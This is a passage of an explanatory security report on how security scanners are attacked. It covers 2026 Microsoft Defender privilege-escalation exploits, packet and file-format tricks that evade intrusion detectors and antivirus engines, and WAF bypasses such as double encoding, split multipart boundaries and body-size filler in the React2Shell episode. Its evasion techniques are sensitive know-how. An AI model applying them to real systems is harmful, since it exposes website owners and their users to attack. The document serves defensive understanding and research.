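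That first flaw, BlueHammer, appeared on 3 April and lets an ordinary user gain higher rights. Microsoft (2026) and the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-33825* (2026), attribute it to insufficiently fine-grained access control. STAR Labs (2026) classed it as link following, based on an eight-stage chain described by the security company Qualys. The two descriptions are compatible, since a program that follows a user's link with its own rights has also failed to control access.

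He found RedSun while studying Microsoft's fix for BlueHammer, and published it on 15 April. Under certain conditions, Defender writes a file it has flagged as suspicious back to its original location, and an attacker can use this to overwrite system files. As with AVGater, the danger is that the scanner writes a file on the attacker's behalf. UnDefend, also from April, gives the attacker no extra rights. Even when run from a standard account, UnDefend stops Defender from receiving new virus definitions, according to IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft Defender*.

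Help Net Security reported that the security company Huntress soon saw an intruder use all three programs. CISA added BlueHammer to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 22 April, according to NIST (2026). In May, Microsoft acknowledged attacks on CVE-2026-41091, a flaw in which Defender's engine did not properly resolve links before opening files. This may be the official number for RedSun, since both involve misusing Defender's file operations to gain higher rights, but the connection is uncertain.

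RoguePlanet followed on 9 June, the day of Microsoft's monthly security updates. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-49756 · Microsoft · Malware Protection Engine* (2026) describes it as a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw in how Defender cleans up malware. Microsoft (2026) categorized it as link following, the class of flaw that RACK911 Labs had reported to the whole industry, including Microsoft, years earlier.

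Malwarebytes' *ShieldBreak bypasses Microsoft’s patch for earlier Defender flaw* (2026) explains that ShieldBreak, published in August, got around Microsoft's fix for RoguePlanet. Microsoft (2026) fixed ShieldBreak on 3 September and noted that computers with Defender switched off were not exploitable. Within about a week, the researcher released ShieldCrash and claimed that Microsoft had changed several places in the code but missed one. Xakep's *Появился новый 0-day-эксплоит ShieldCrash для повышения привилегий через Microsoft Defender* (2026) reports that the published version can use SYSTEM rights to read any file but can't write files. The researcher says that the underlying flaw would allow full control.

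In SecurityWeek's *New ‘ShieldCrash’ Zero-Day Exploit Targets Microsoft Defender* (2026), Ensar Seker of the security company SOCRadar concluded that Defender might need a more comprehensive redesign rather than another narrow patch. Two successive fixes appear to have closed one route and left another open, which supports his conclusion. However, Microsoft had not confirmed ShieldCrash when he said this, which weakens the evidence. SOCRadar itself considered it unproven that all supported versions of Windows were affected.

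BigDiskBuster, another program from September, blocks Defender's updates by a different method from UnDefend's. Defender appears to be working normally, so the user may not notice that its definitions are out of date.

| Flaw | Kind | Known attacks | Fix | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueHammer, CVE-2026-33825 | Access control or link following | Yes | April, platform version 4.18.26030.3011 | Help Net Security, MITRE |
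| RedSun | Flagged file written back to disk | Yes | Uncertain, possibly the fix for CVE-2026-41091 | Help Net Security, Maruccia |
| UnDefend, CVE-2026-45498 | Denial of service, blocks updates | Yes | May, platform version 4.18.26040.7 | IlSoftware.it, Help Net Security |
| CVE-2026-41091 | Link following | Yes | May, engine version 1.1.26040.8 | Help Net Security |
| RoguePlanet, CVE-2026-50656 | Time of check to time of use | None known to Microsoft in June | 8 July | Microsoft, Malwarebytes |
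| ShieldBreak, CVE-2026-69414 | Access control, bypasses the RoguePlanet fix | None known to Microsoft on 3 September | 3 September, engine version 1.1.26080.3 | Microsoft |
| ShieldCrash | Bypasses the ShieldBreak fix, reads protected files | No confirmed case | None confirmed in September | SOCRadar, Xakep |
| BigDiskBuster | Denial of service, blocks updates | No confirmed case | None in September | IlSoftware.it |

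ShieldCrash and BigDiskBuster were probably still unpatched in mid-October. Microsoft's 13 October release fixed three flaws that were already public or under attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026), but these two were not among them. Microsoft could still have fixed them, because it also updates Defender's engine outside the monthly release.

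To use any of these attacks, an intruder must already be able to run programs on the computer. The attacks are still useful to an intruder with an ordinary account who wants to control the whole machine or stop the scanner from receiving information about new malware. By September the same researcher had published attack programs for products from Kaspersky, Avast and CrowdStrike as well as Microsoft. Kaspersky and Avast had fixed their flaws by 10 September, while CrowdStrike was still examining the report.

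## How can a scanner and its target read the same data differently?

A scanner and the program it protects usually have separate parsers. If the two parsers treat unusual input differently, an attacker can write data that passes the scanner and harms the target. The scanner may have the right signature and still miss the attack, because the text it searches differs from the text the target acts on. Researchers demonstrated this for network traffic in 1998 and for files in 2012. Theoretical computer science helps explain why these differences are so hard to rule out.

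### Packets that only one side accepts

A network intrusion detector watches traffic and raises an alarm when it finds an attack. Most commercial detectors of the 1990s were passive, meaning they copied packets as they crossed the network and searched them for signatures. One signature was "phf", the name of a vulnerable web server script that an attacker could reach with the request "GET /cgi-bin/phf?".

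Packets can arrive out of order, so TCP, the protocol that carries web traffic, gives each one a sequence number that the receiver uses to reassemble the data. The detector has to reassemble the data too, or it would miss a signature spread over several packets. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) described two ways to make the detector's version differ from the target's. In insertion, the detector accepts a packet that the target rejects, so its version contains text that the target never processes. In evasion, the detector rejects a packet that the target accepts, so its version lacks text that the target processes.

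Suppose an attacker sends "phf" one letter at a time and adds an extra packet with a wrong checksum. A checksum is a number calculated from a packet's contents so that the receiver can detect damage. The target checks the checksum, but the detector doesn't and keeps whichever letter arrives first for each position.

| Packet | Position | Letter | Checksum | Detector | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
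| 1 | 1 | p | Correct | Keeps p | Keeps p |
| 2 | 2 | x | Wrong | Keeps x | Rejects the packet |
| 3 | 2 | h | Correct | Ignores h, because position 2 is full | Keeps h |
| 4 | 3 | f | Correct | Keeps f | Keeps f |

The detector assembles "pxf" and raises no alarm. The target assembles "phf" and runs the script.

TCP allows the packet that opens a connection to carry data, but some detectors ignored that data. An attacker could evade them with three packets. If the opening packet carries "p" and the next two carry "h" and "f", such a detector searches only "hf", while the target assembles "phf".

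A detector is open to insertion if it is less strict than its target, and to evasion if it is stricter. To avoid both, it must accept exactly the packets the target accepts. Real attacks are harder than these examples, since an attacker can rarely add or hide single letters at will. But the attacker can use the same tricks to confuse the detector about the sequence numbers, and the detector may then lose track of the whole connection.

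### What the traffic leaves out

A vendor can easily make a detector verify checksums. But Ptacek and Newsham argued that in other cases the traffic doesn't contain enough information to determine what the target will do with a packet.

For example, every packet carries a limit on the number of routers it may pass through. Suppose there are ten routers between the attacker and the detector, and two more between the detector and the target. If the attacker sets the limit to 11, the packet passes the detector, but the eleventh router discards it before it reaches the target. The packet is valid, so the detector can recognise the trick only if it knows the layout of the network behind it.

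Overlapping data causes a similar problem. An attacker can send two packets that cover some of the same positions in the stream but contain different letters. Windows NT 4.0 always kept the older data, while Linux and FreeBSD replaced it with the newer data in some overlaps. Solaris 2.6 also replaced older data in some TCP overlaps, but kept it when the overlap was between fragments, the pieces a network makes when it splits a packet that is too large. One computer could therefore reconstruct an attack from the same packets that another would read as nonsense.

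Even a detector that knows the target's operating system can be wrong about which packets the target accepts, because a computer that runs out of memory discards packets it would otherwise keep. The target's replies help only a little, because a TCP acknowledgment shows only how far the receiver has got in the stream and can cover several packets. If an attacker sends two packets with the same sequence number and different contents, the acknowledgment doesn't show which one the target used.

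Ptacek and Newsham tested three commercial detectors (RealSecure, NetRanger and SessionWall-3) and NFR, a monitoring engine that customers could use to build a detector. They sent the phf request to a FreeBSD computer in 27 scripted tests, most of which manipulated the packets. In almost all the tests, a program on that computer printed what it received, so they could compare each detector's verdict with what had reached the target.

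None of the four scanners reported the attack when the request arrived in fragments. Three missed it when a single packet arrived out of order, which also happens in normal traffic. SessionWall-3 was the strictest and resisted all three insertion tests, but it missed an attack in the packet that opens the connection. The comparison is incomplete because the two researchers could not run seven of the tests on NetRanger. They also warned against treating the number of failures as a score.

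Most of these failures were ordinary mistakes that a vendor could fix, so the tests mainly show how immature the products were. They are weaker evidence that a passive detector can never be fully reliable, because that claim rests on the missing information, which better programming can't supply. As a partial remedy, the researchers suggested that a detector report overlapping packets, which are rare in normal traffic, even if it can't tell how the target interpreted them.

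### Files with a false type or a false structure

Antivirus engines have the same problem with files. *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (Jana and Shmatikov, 2012) describes 45 ways to get a known virus past at least one of the 36 antivirus scanners tested, and every scanner was vulnerable to several of them.

Jana and Shmatikov's "chameleon" attacks exploit the way a scanner guesses a file's type. ClamAV, for example, looked for known strings at fixed positions in the file and stopped at the first match. A TAR archive begins with the name of the first file inside it, which the sender can choose. They renamed the EICAR test file to "[aliases].com" and put it in a TAR archive. Because the archive began with "[aliases]", ClamAV mistook it for a settings file called mirc.ini and didn't open it. It searched for the EICAR string only at the beginning of the archive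 and found nothing. The tar program unpacked the archive as usual.

The researchers also got an infected CAB archive past ClamAV by putting the four bytes that mark an MPEG file in front of it. ClamAV treated the archive as an MPEG video and skipped it, because no major virus affected MPEG videos. The program that unpacks CAB archives ignored the extra bytes and extracted the virus.

In "werewolf" attacks, the scanner identifies the file's type correctly but misreads its structure. The most successful one, which got past 35 of the 36 scanners, used a TAR archive with a clean file followed by an infected one. Each file in the archive has a header that gives its length, and a program uses this length to find the next header. The researchers changed the length in the first header so that it pointed into the middle of the second. Most scanners followed it and missed the infected file. The tar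 program checked the first header's checksum, found it was wrong, and searched ahead for the marker "ustar", which led it to the infected file.

Ignoring the checksum was sensible, since a damaged archive can also contain a virus. But the scanners found less in the archive than tar did, even though tar is the stricter parser, because the failed check made tar look for the next header in a different way.

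Other werewolf attacks used features that the scanners' programmers had overlooked or misunderstood:

| Change to the file | What the target did | Scanners that missed the virus |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a file in a TAR archive a length far beyond the end of the archive | GNU tar printed a warning and extracted the file | 29 of 36 |
| Split the test virus between two compressed streams in one GZIP file | gzip joined the streams | 20 of 36 |
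| Changed the byte in a Linux program that gives the order of bytes in its numbers | Linux ignored that byte and loaded the program | 12 of 36 |

Jana and Shmatikov wrote a program to find many of these differences automatically. It changed one field in the header of a harmless file and checked whether the file's normal application still accepted it. If so, the program made the same change to an infected file and submitted that to the scanners. It found dozens of parsing errors in 21 products.

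The researchers changed only the information that describes a file's type and structure, and left the malicious code intact. They counted an attack only if the scanner had recognised the original file, so the scanner already had a signature for the virus and a better one would not have helped. Running the suspicious code to observe its behaviour would not have helped either if the scanner could not find the code.

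The results apply more to mail servers and online scanning services than to desktop computers. The researchers used VirusTotal, a website that runs the command-line versions of many scanners, which don't observe what happens when somebody opens the file. On a desktop, a scanner can check a file again when the user extracts it from an archive and opens it. That doesn't help with formats the user never unpacks. For example, ClamAV still missed a macro virus in an altered Word document when OpenOffice opened it on the same computer.

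*Easy to Fool?* (Ehteshamifar, Gross and colleagues, 2019) later tested 41 scanners with 1,395 malicious PDF files, and some disguise worked against every scanner but one. However, most of the disguises hid the malicious code or made it behave harmlessly during the scan, so the study provides little evidence about parsing discrepancies.

### Can anyone check that two parsers agree?

Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues give a more general explanation in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2011). Their approach, language-theoretic security, treats a program's valid inputs as a language and its parser as a machine that decides whether an input belongs to that language. When a specification leaves cases open, programmers fill the gaps differently, and their programs accept what Sassaman and colleagues call "mutually intelligible dialects". The programs work together in normal use,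 so nobody notices the differences until someone looks for them.

Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues give an example in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* that involves the certificates that prove a website's identity. One test certificate contained the names www.badguy.com, two banks and an asterisk. The OpenSSL library returned only the first name. Internet Explorer accepted the certificate for both banks, and Firefox accepted it for any website. A checker that relied on OpenSSL could therefore have approved a certificate for the attacker's own site that also worked for the banks.

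Programs also read data differently because they tolerate malformed input. A specification usually defines only valid input, so each tolerant program repairs the rest in its own way. Jon Postel, who helped design the internet's protocols, advised programmers to be liberal in what they accept from others. *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2012) attributes much of the internet's insecurity to misinterpretations of this advice.

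For many formats, no tool can compare any two parsers and always determine correctly whether they agree. This follows from a theorem about grammars that Sassaman and colleagues use. A grammar is a finite set of rules that generates all the valid strings of a language. Context-free grammars allow parts to nest inside each other, like brackets within brackets. No algorithm can always determine whether any two context-free grammars generate the same language, and the same is true of more powerful classes of grammar. Such an algorithm does exist for regular grammars, which can't describe unlimited nesting, and for deterministic context-free grammars, where a parser can read the input from left to right without guessing.

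The theorem rules out a single method that works for every pair of parsers, but someone may still be able to prove that two particular parsers agree. A program can also look for disagreements by generating strings one after another and testing each against both context-free grammars. It will eventually find a difference if there is one. If there is none, the search never ends, and the tester can't know whether a difference is still to come. A limit on file size makes the search finite but not practical, since the number of possible files of just 100 bytes has 241 digits.

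The theorem also covers only which inputs are valid. Two parsers can accept exactly the same inputs but interpret them differently, which can make an attack possible. For example, Windows NT and Linux both accepted overlapping packets but kept different data.

It is not always clear which formats the theorem applies to. Sassaman and colleagues say that a format is beyond the context-free class if one value in it affects the structure of another part, as a length field does. That would include most network protocols. But Valero Mejia, in a thesis on the subject, found vague or contradictory statements in the literature about how powerful a grammar such features need. A one-byte length field, for instance, has only 256 possible values, so even a very simple parser could treat each value as a separate case.

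The theorem therefore can't prove that a given scanner disagrees with its target. The evidence that independent parsers disagree is empirical. Jana and Shmatikov cite a list of 743 compatibility bugs between OpenOffice and Microsoft Office, 238 of which involved file processing. These bugs arose without an attacker, even though OpenOffice's programmers were trying to match Microsoft's behaviour.

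Designers of new formats can avoid many of these disagreements. Sassaman and colleagues recommend formats simple enough that an algorithm can decide whether two parsers are equivalent, and they consider JSON close to what they want for complex data. For an existing language such as SQL, they suggest that each application define the small subset it needs and reject everything else. A general file scanner cannot be as strict. According to a study that Jana and Shmatikov cite, up to 68 percent of Windows programs in circulation deviate from the official format, so a scanner that blocked them all would be useless.

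### Imitating the target

The discrepancy would disappear if the scanner parsed every input exactly as its target does. This is feasible when there is one target and its behaviour is well known. Even then, the scanner has to reproduce the target's mistakes as well as its intended behaviour, and programmers have to update the scanner whenever the target changes. An existing engine can load a new virus signature as data, but a change in parsing usually requires new code.

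A mail server may protect thousands of computers that run different programs, and its operator may not know which programs those are. These programs can handle the same file differently. For example, GNU tar extracted the infected file from the TAR archive with the excessive length, but 7-Zip could not. File Roller, a graphical program that uses GNU tar, also failed because it interpreted tar's warning as an error. Versions of the same program can differ too, as GNU tar stopped supporting one type of header after version 1.16.

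The scanner would have to parse the file in every way these programs might and check all the results. Some files are valid in two formats at once. Jana and Shmatikov joined a clean TAR archive to an infected ZIP archive, and the contents depended on which program opened the file. Twenty of the 36 scanners missed the virus.

Imitating the target also takes computing power. Ptacek and Newsham pointed out that a detector has to simulate the network behaviour of all the machines it watches, while each machine handles only its own traffic, so the detector is easier to overload. Every parser added to a scanner also gives an attacker another place to look for a memory error.

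Scanning with several products has the same disadvantage and doesn't reliably solve the problem. Some of the attacks got past all 36 scanners, and an attacker can combine several attacks in one file.

Another option is to open the file in the real application inside a virtual machine and watch for malicious behaviour. This avoids a second parser, but the virtual machine needs the same programs and versions as the computers it protects. It also has to respond as a user would. After Jana and Shmatikov changed the first two bytes of an infected RAR archive to "MZ", the mark of a Windows program, no scanner detected the virus, but the RAR program could repair the archive and extract it. Some archive programs ask the user before making such a repair, so the virtual machine would have to approve it. Some malware stays inactive when it detects a virtual machine.

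The scanner can also share the target's parsing code. ClamAV used the libz library, which has similar origins to the gzip program, and both of the researchers' attacks on GZIP files failed against it. But a memory error in shared code affects both programs, and a scanner that waits for the application to parse a file can't protect the application's parser from that file.

Jana and Shmatikov therefore proposed running the application's parser with low privileges and having it pass its result to the scanner. The rest of the application would receive the result only after the scanner approved it. An attacker who took over the parser would gain few rights, and the scanner would not need its own parser for that format. Application developers and antivirus vendors would have to agree on a common interface. In 2012, some archive programs could already call a scanner in a similar way, but other applications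 could not.

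## How do encoding tricks get requests past web application firewalls?

Most tricks that get a request past a WAF work because the WAF and the website's software parse the request differently. Ristic (2012), who wrote the ModSecurity WAF, warned that such a difference could let any type of attack through undetected. Researchers have since found such differences in WAFs from Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and others. In December 2025, a severe flaw became public in React, a library that many websites use. Cloudflare already had a WAF rule in place to block attacks on it, but researchers got past the rule within a day.

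### An apostrophe encoded twice

SQL injection often begins with an apostrophe, because database commands use apostrophes to mark where a piece of text ends. In a web request, %27 stands for an apostrophe and %25 for a percent sign. An attacker can therefore encode the apostrophe as %27 and then encode its percent sign, which gives %2527.

Suppose the WAF decodes each value once before a rule searches it for apostrophes, while the shop's software decodes it twice.

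| Step | WAF | Shop's software |
|---|---|---|
| Received | %2527 | %2527 |
| After the first decoding | %27 | %27 |
| After the second decoding | Does not decode again | ' |

The rule searches %27, finds no apostrophe and lets the request through. The shop's software then pastes a real apostrophe into its database command.

Double decoding usually happens by accident, when a web framework decodes the request automatically and a programmer who doesn't know this decodes it again. A name such as Smith looks the same however often the software decodes it, so ordinary tests don't reveal the mistake.

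The WAF can't solve the problem by always decoding twice. If a customer asks in a support form what %27 means, the browser sends the %27 as %2527. An application that decodes once stores a harmless question, but a WAF that decodes twice finds an apostrophe and may block the customer. The right number of decodings depends on the application, and one WAF may protect many applications. The WAF could instead keep decoding until the text stops changing, which would remove any number of encoding layers but produce more false alarms.

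### Character sets, repeated fields and long bodies

Attackers can also hide letters by using an unusual character set. In UTF-8, the most common encoding on the web, an English letter takes up one byte. In UTF-16LE it takes up two, the second of which is zero, so a rule that searches the raw bytes for "select" won't find the word. The website's software still recovers the word if it follows a label in the request that names the character set. In *$170k in Bypasses* (2026), the security company Hacktron describes using this method against a WAF run by the hosting company Vercel. When Vercel began to reject unusual character sets, Hacktron put two contradictory labels in the request. The WAF relied on the harmless one, while the website's parser used the other.

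A form field can also appear twice in a request, and web technologies differ in which copy they use. If the WAF checks the first copy and the application uses the last, an attacker can put something harmless in the first and the attack in the last. Wood (2012) asked on a security mailing list for a table of how WAFs handle repeated fields, because anyone could then find applications that handle them differently from a given WAF. Checking every copy separately is safer but still fails if the application joins the copies, since each may contain only part of the attack.

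Multipart bodies, which browsers use for file uploads, give attackers many more ways to get requests past a WAF. A header defines a boundary, a piece of text that separates the parts of the body. An internet standard allows the sender to split a long header value into numbered pieces. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) describes a request that contained one complete boundary and a different one split into pieces. The WAF used the complete boundary, so it didn't find the part with the attack. The website's framework joined the pieces, used the resulting boundary and read the attack as an ordinary form field.

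Even a WAF that extracts the right text may not be able to interpret it. In 2022, researchers at the security company Claroty found an SQL injection flaw in a Cambium product. According to Security Affairs, the attack worked against the on-premises version, but Amazon's WAF blocked it on the cloud version. The researchers then added JSON syntax to the attack. Databases can process JSON inside an SQL command, but the WAF's rules could not parse it, so the WAF let the request through.

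Claroty's *{JS-ON: Security-OFF}* reports that the same method worked against WAFs from Palo Alto Networks, Cloudflare, F5 and Imperva, although most database engines had supported JSON for a decade. All five vendors, including Amazon, updated their products, according to Industrial Cyber's *Claroty’s Team82 develops generic bypass of WAF*. OWASP CRS's *A new rule to prevent SQL in JSON* (2023) cites Claroty's research and describes a rule against the method that was added to the OWASP rule set in February 2023. Amazon's WAF had stopped a working attack on an unknown flaw, but only until the attackers studied the WAF itself.

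The last method doesn't depend on a parsing mistake. If a WAF inspects only the beginning of a long body, as ModSecurity does under its ProcessPartial setting, an attacker can put enough filler in front of the attack to push it past the inspected part. Cloudflare's inspection limit was 128 kilobytes until December 2025, while Next.js, a popular React framework, accepts bodies of up to one megabyte by default. An attack that began between those two limits could reach a Next.js website without inspection.

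### From a list of tricks to automatic search

Ristic worked on ModSecurity from 2002 to 2009 and presented his research on these disguises in 2012. *Protocol-Level WAF Evasion*, his paper for Qualys, the security company where he then worked, says most earlier work on the subject dealt with tools that inspect network traffic. He focused instead on how a WAF reads the address, fields and multipart body of a request. The slides from his talk, Black Hat's *Protocol-Level Evasion of Web Application Firewalls* (2012), mention a WAF he once evaded by adding a single character to a valid request. He also released a tool that tests a WAF for about 150 such techniques, according to TahawulTech's *New tool to bypass web app firewall released* (2012).

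*ModSecurity and ModSecurity Core Rule Set Multipart Bypasses* (Ristic, 2012) traces the weakness to the way WAFs forward requests. It explains that a WAF on a reverse proxy usually handles the HTTP connection itself but only inspects the rest of the data and passes it on unchanged.

His warning applied particularly to virtual patches, WAF rules that block attacks on one known flaw until the site's owner repairs the software. Black Hat's *Confessions of a WAF Developer* (2012) calls them "especially vulnerable" to this type of evasion. One likely reason is that a virtual patch often covers a single address and field, so the rule never runs if the WAF misreads either. A general rule against SQL injection checks every field, so it doesn't depend on finding the right one.

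Ristic's tool could only test for techniques that somebody had already thought of. In *Break the Wall from Bottom*, Wang, Chen and colleagues presented WAF Manis, a framework that searches for new ones automatically. They ran it on 14 WAFs and 20 web frameworks, according to Black Hat's summary of the 2024 talk.

Akhavani and colleagues also automated the search, but concentrated on the format of the request body. They fuzzed the AWS, Azure, Google Cloud Armor, Cloudflare and ModSecurity WAFs. Their program started with a valid request containing a simple attack that all five normally block. It then altered parts of the request other than the attack, for example by inserting a zero byte into a field name or removing the line break before a boundary. Small test websites behind the WAFs, built with seven common frameworks, parsed the requests that got through.

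A request counted as a bypass only if it passed the WAF and the website recovered the attack from it. Most WAFs let malformed requests through because they can't parse them, but websites often can't parse them either. The researchers estimated that without the second condition, more than half of their altered requests could have looked like successes.

The researchers sent 373,670 requests and then discarded every alteration that a bypass didn't need. This left 1,207 bypasses: 557 in JSON, 351 in multipart bodies and 299 in XML. They counted bypasses separately for each pair of WAF and framework, so one trick can be counted several times. They also sorted the bypasses into 24 classes, which gives a better idea of how many different tricks there were.

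The study's abstract lists all five WAFs, but none of the bypasses worked against AWS's. The researchers see this as evidence that a WAF can avoid these discrepancies by following the standards properly. Correct parsing wouldn't have stopped Claroty's attack on AWS's WAF, though, because that attack exploited a gap in the WAF's coverage of SQL.

Some of the other results may be out of date. Azure and ModSecurity ran version 3.0 of the OWASP rules in the tests. Microsoft replied that it was retiring that version and that the successor fixed the problem. Cloudflare confirmed the bypasses and said it was working on a fix.

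An attacker can use a multipart trick only on a website that accepts multipart bodies. Akhavani and colleagues tested about 50 password-reset pages and reported that more than 90 percent accepted multipart bodies in place of ordinary form encoding. With so few pages, this is a rough estimate for the web as a whole, and the researchers sent no attacks to those sites. If the estimate is approximately right, an attacker can often choose a format that the site's own pages never use.

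### Rewriting the request

Akhavani and colleagues also built a program called HTTP-Normalizer to remove the discrepancies. It parses each multipart body with a strict parser generated from the grammar in the official standards. If the body is malformed or uses an outdated feature, the program rejects it. Otherwise it writes a new body from only the necessary parts and forwards that. This addresses the weakness that Ristic described, because the website no longer receives the sender's original, whose odd spacing or duplicate boundary it might have interpreted differently from the firewall.

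The researchers tested the program with 63 bypasses from all 12 multipart classes. It rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight into standard form, which Cloudflare's WAF then blocked. The program also accepted all the valid bodies from the test collections of three software projects.

The result is convincing for multipart bodies, but the program doesn't handle JSON or XML, which account for 856 of the 1,207 bypasses (71 percent). The test collections also give little evidence of how many legitimate requests a busy website would lose, since real browsers and apps don't always follow the standards. The researchers described the program as a proof of concept and acknowledged that WAF vendors must consider compatibility with their customers' software.

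A normaliser also can't remove a discrepancy that arises after the request is parsed. The value %2527 is valid, so a strict parser would forward it, and a website that decodes it twice would still get an apostrophe.

### React2Shell

On 29 November 2025, Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw in React to Meta, which develops it. React can run parts of a web page on the server, and the server failed to check the types of the data it received for this purpose. An attacker without an account on the website could therefore run their own code on the server with a single request. The flaw, CVE-2025-55182 or React2Shell, received a severity score of 10 out of 10.

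Before the React flaw became public, Vercel, the company behind Next.js, told Cloudflare, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other providers about it. Cloudflare's firewall rule went live on 2 December, the day before React's developers published the flaw and the fix (Cloudflare, *WAF Release*, 2025). The rule covered free and paying customers, but Cloudflare (2025) still urged them all to update React immediately.

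Davidson and his research partner, Sylvie Mayer, knew the flaw best and were the first to try to get past the rule. They wanted to report vulnerable websites to companies that pay for such reports, but Cloudflare blocked their exploit because it contained an expression needed to reach the JavaScript function that runs text as code. They spent about ten hours looking for another way to reach that function. Mayer then remembered that many WAFs inspect a request body only up to a certain size. She put roughly 500 kilobytes of filler in front of the expression, and the exploit worked the same night. They sent their findings to Cloudflare.

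Cloudflare began raising its limit to match that of Next.js, as it explained after an outage during this work. Attackers were also using filler to get past major vendors' rules, according to *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, an advisory from the security vendor Miggo.

Davidson (2025) reports in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that a working exploit became public about 30 hours after disclosure. Sylvie believes this happened much sooner because Amazon had published its WAF rules. People who worked with the exploit's author told her that the rules were a big clue to how the attack worked. Her account is second-hand but plausible, since attackers can read a rule that blocks one particular expression and learn that the expression matters. They also got information from the fix to React's source code, so nobody can tell how much sooner the exploit appeared because of the rules.

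Vercel then offered $50,000 for each new technique that bypassed its WAF. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* reports that 116 researchers submitted 156 reports. Vercel counted 20 different techniques, while Sylvie counted 23 that Vercel paid for. Vercel updated the rules 20 times in the first 48 hours, and its average response time fell from two hours to thirty minutes.

Davidson and Sylvie used a more elaborate version of the double-encoded apostrophe. They found a way to make React decode the same piece of JSON repeatedly, so if the WAF removed a fixed number of layers of encoding, they could add one more. Two of their five paid bypasses used this method, the second with two additional layers, which suggests that Vercel's first fix still had a fixed limit. Vercel says its WAF now decodes until no encoding is left.

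Hacktron's team found five bypasses and worked out the WAF's behaviour from its responses. At first the WAF forwarded any request that it could not parse, so a single invalid byte in a header was enough to get past it. After Vercel reversed this, the researchers found other ways to make the WAF and the website interpret the boundary differently. The last version they observed removed zero bytes, undid the JSON encoding and searched the entire body for the forbidden expressions instead of parsing the form.

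Searching whole bodies ended the disagreements about boundaries, but it slowed inspection and could cause false alarms. It was practical because the rule looked for expressions that rarely occur in normal requests. A rule against SQL injection would probably block far too much if it searched whole bodies, because ordinary messages contain apostrophes and words such as "select".

Other bypasses changed the attack itself. Of the ten bypasses that maple3142 and Ginoah describe in *Playing Cat and Mouse with WAF*, five exploited differences in HTTP parsing and five used a new route through React's code. A perfect HTTP parser would have stopped only the first five.

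### What a delay is worth

Hacktron concludes from this episode that attackers who try hard enough will get past WAFs. The operators don't really dispute this. Vercel wrote that "platform protections only buy time", and Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* states that network protection can't replace fixing the software. The operators disagree with their critics about how valuable that time is.

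The operators' published numbers aren't enough to settle this. Cloudflare's rules matched 582 million requests between 3 and 11 December, and Vercel says it blocked more than six million exploit attempts. But several of the ten most common tools in Cloudflare's data had Assetnote in their names. Assetnote's scanner helps people find unpatched websites, so many of the matches were probably security checks. Davidson also saw fake exploits spread rapidly in the first days, and these would have failed on a typical website even without a WAF.

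Cloudflare's data on request sizes is more informative. Ninety-nine percent of matching requests were smaller than 66.5 kilobytes, so hardly any of those senders had used enough filler to exceed even the old limit. However, Cloudflare could only measure requests that its rules recognised, so the data can't show how common successful bypasses were.

Vercel has better evidence on that question because it added a second protection inside the websites' own software. This blocks the final step of the attack and alerts Vercel, so an exploit that gets past the WAF leaves a trace. On 19 December the second protection covered 96 percent of Vercel's traffic, and the company said "with high confidence" that its WAF had been extraordinarily effective, but it didn't say how many bypasses it had recorded. Around 4 December, Sylvie had found a site on Vercel where the exploit worked as soon as it was past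 the WAF, so the alerts probably missed some attacks in the first days.

Davidson did not sell a WAF and had spent days trying to get past them, but he said the coordination with WAF and infrastructure providers had "a meaningful security benefit". Some of that benefit came from protections that certain providers had in the software that runs the websites, rather than from WAF rules. For example, the exploit could not run on Cloudflare's Workers platform.

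The delay was useful because many owners could not update immediately. An update can break a website, and some owners didn't know they used the vulnerable code. Next.js contains its own copy of React, so many tools that check software for known flaws failed to report it. A rule that stopped copied exploits for even a few days helped these owners. It was much less useful to an organisation that a skilled attacker had singled out, because Davidson and Sylvie needed only one day to get past Cloudflare.

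A rule can also remain useful after the emergency. Vercel turned every confirmed bypass into an automatic test that runs whenever the WAF changes. An earlier public contest to defeat ModSecurity's SQL injection rules drew over 650 participants and led to a major revision of the rules, according to LevelBlue's *ModSecurity SQL Injection Challenge*. When React's developers disclosed more flaws in May 2026, Cloudflare's rules for two earlier ones already covered some of the new attacks, according to its *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026). Cloudflare again told customers to install the fixes.

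The critics are right about owners who treat the delay as a repair. Sylvie reports that Vercel's chief executive claimed several times that the firewall completely protected vulnerable websites, after she had already bypassed it. An owner who believes such a claim may postpone the update until the protection fails. The risk is greater for flaws in a company's own software, such as the SQL injection in our online shop, because no vendor will publish a fix. The WAF rule may then stay in place for years, giving attackers time to study it.

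Language models may shorten the delay. After the contest, Hacktron gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a reconstruction of Vercel's WAF, a vulnerable website and tools for sending requests. The model found every bypass the team had found by hand, and a few more with the right prompts. Its task was easier than the original researchers', because Hacktron had built the reconstruction from what it had learned from the bypasses, and the model could read the reconstruction's source code. Given only an encoded attack and a request to find a bypass, the model made little progress. An attacker could set up a similar test environment for ModSecurity, though, because its source code and the OWASP rules are public.

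## When have real attackers broken in through a security scanner?

Publicly known break-ins through a scanner's inspection code are rare, but two were serious. In 2004, the Witty worm infected about 12,000 computers through their own security software. From October 2022, spies took over Barracuda email gateways by sending them attachments to scan. The Symantec and FireEye flaws, by contrast, are laboratory findings that Project Zero reported to the vendors. Attackers have more often entered security products through management pages, remote-access functions or excessive permissions, which have little to do with inspecting input.

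### The Witty worm

Internet Security Systems (ISS) sold firewalls and intrusion detectors, including RealSecure, which Ptacek and Newsham had tested in 1998. Several ISS products shared a module that parsed network traffic, including messages from ICQ, an early chat program. *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (Kumar, Paxson and Weaver, 2005) describes a stack overflow in the ICQ parser, which copied each packet into a fixed-size buffer regardless of the packet's length.

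The parser treated a packet as ICQ if it had the right headers and came from port 4000, which the sender chooses. The victim didn't need to use ICQ or have any program waiting for the packet. Without the ISS product, a computer that didn't use ICQ would normally have discarded the packet.

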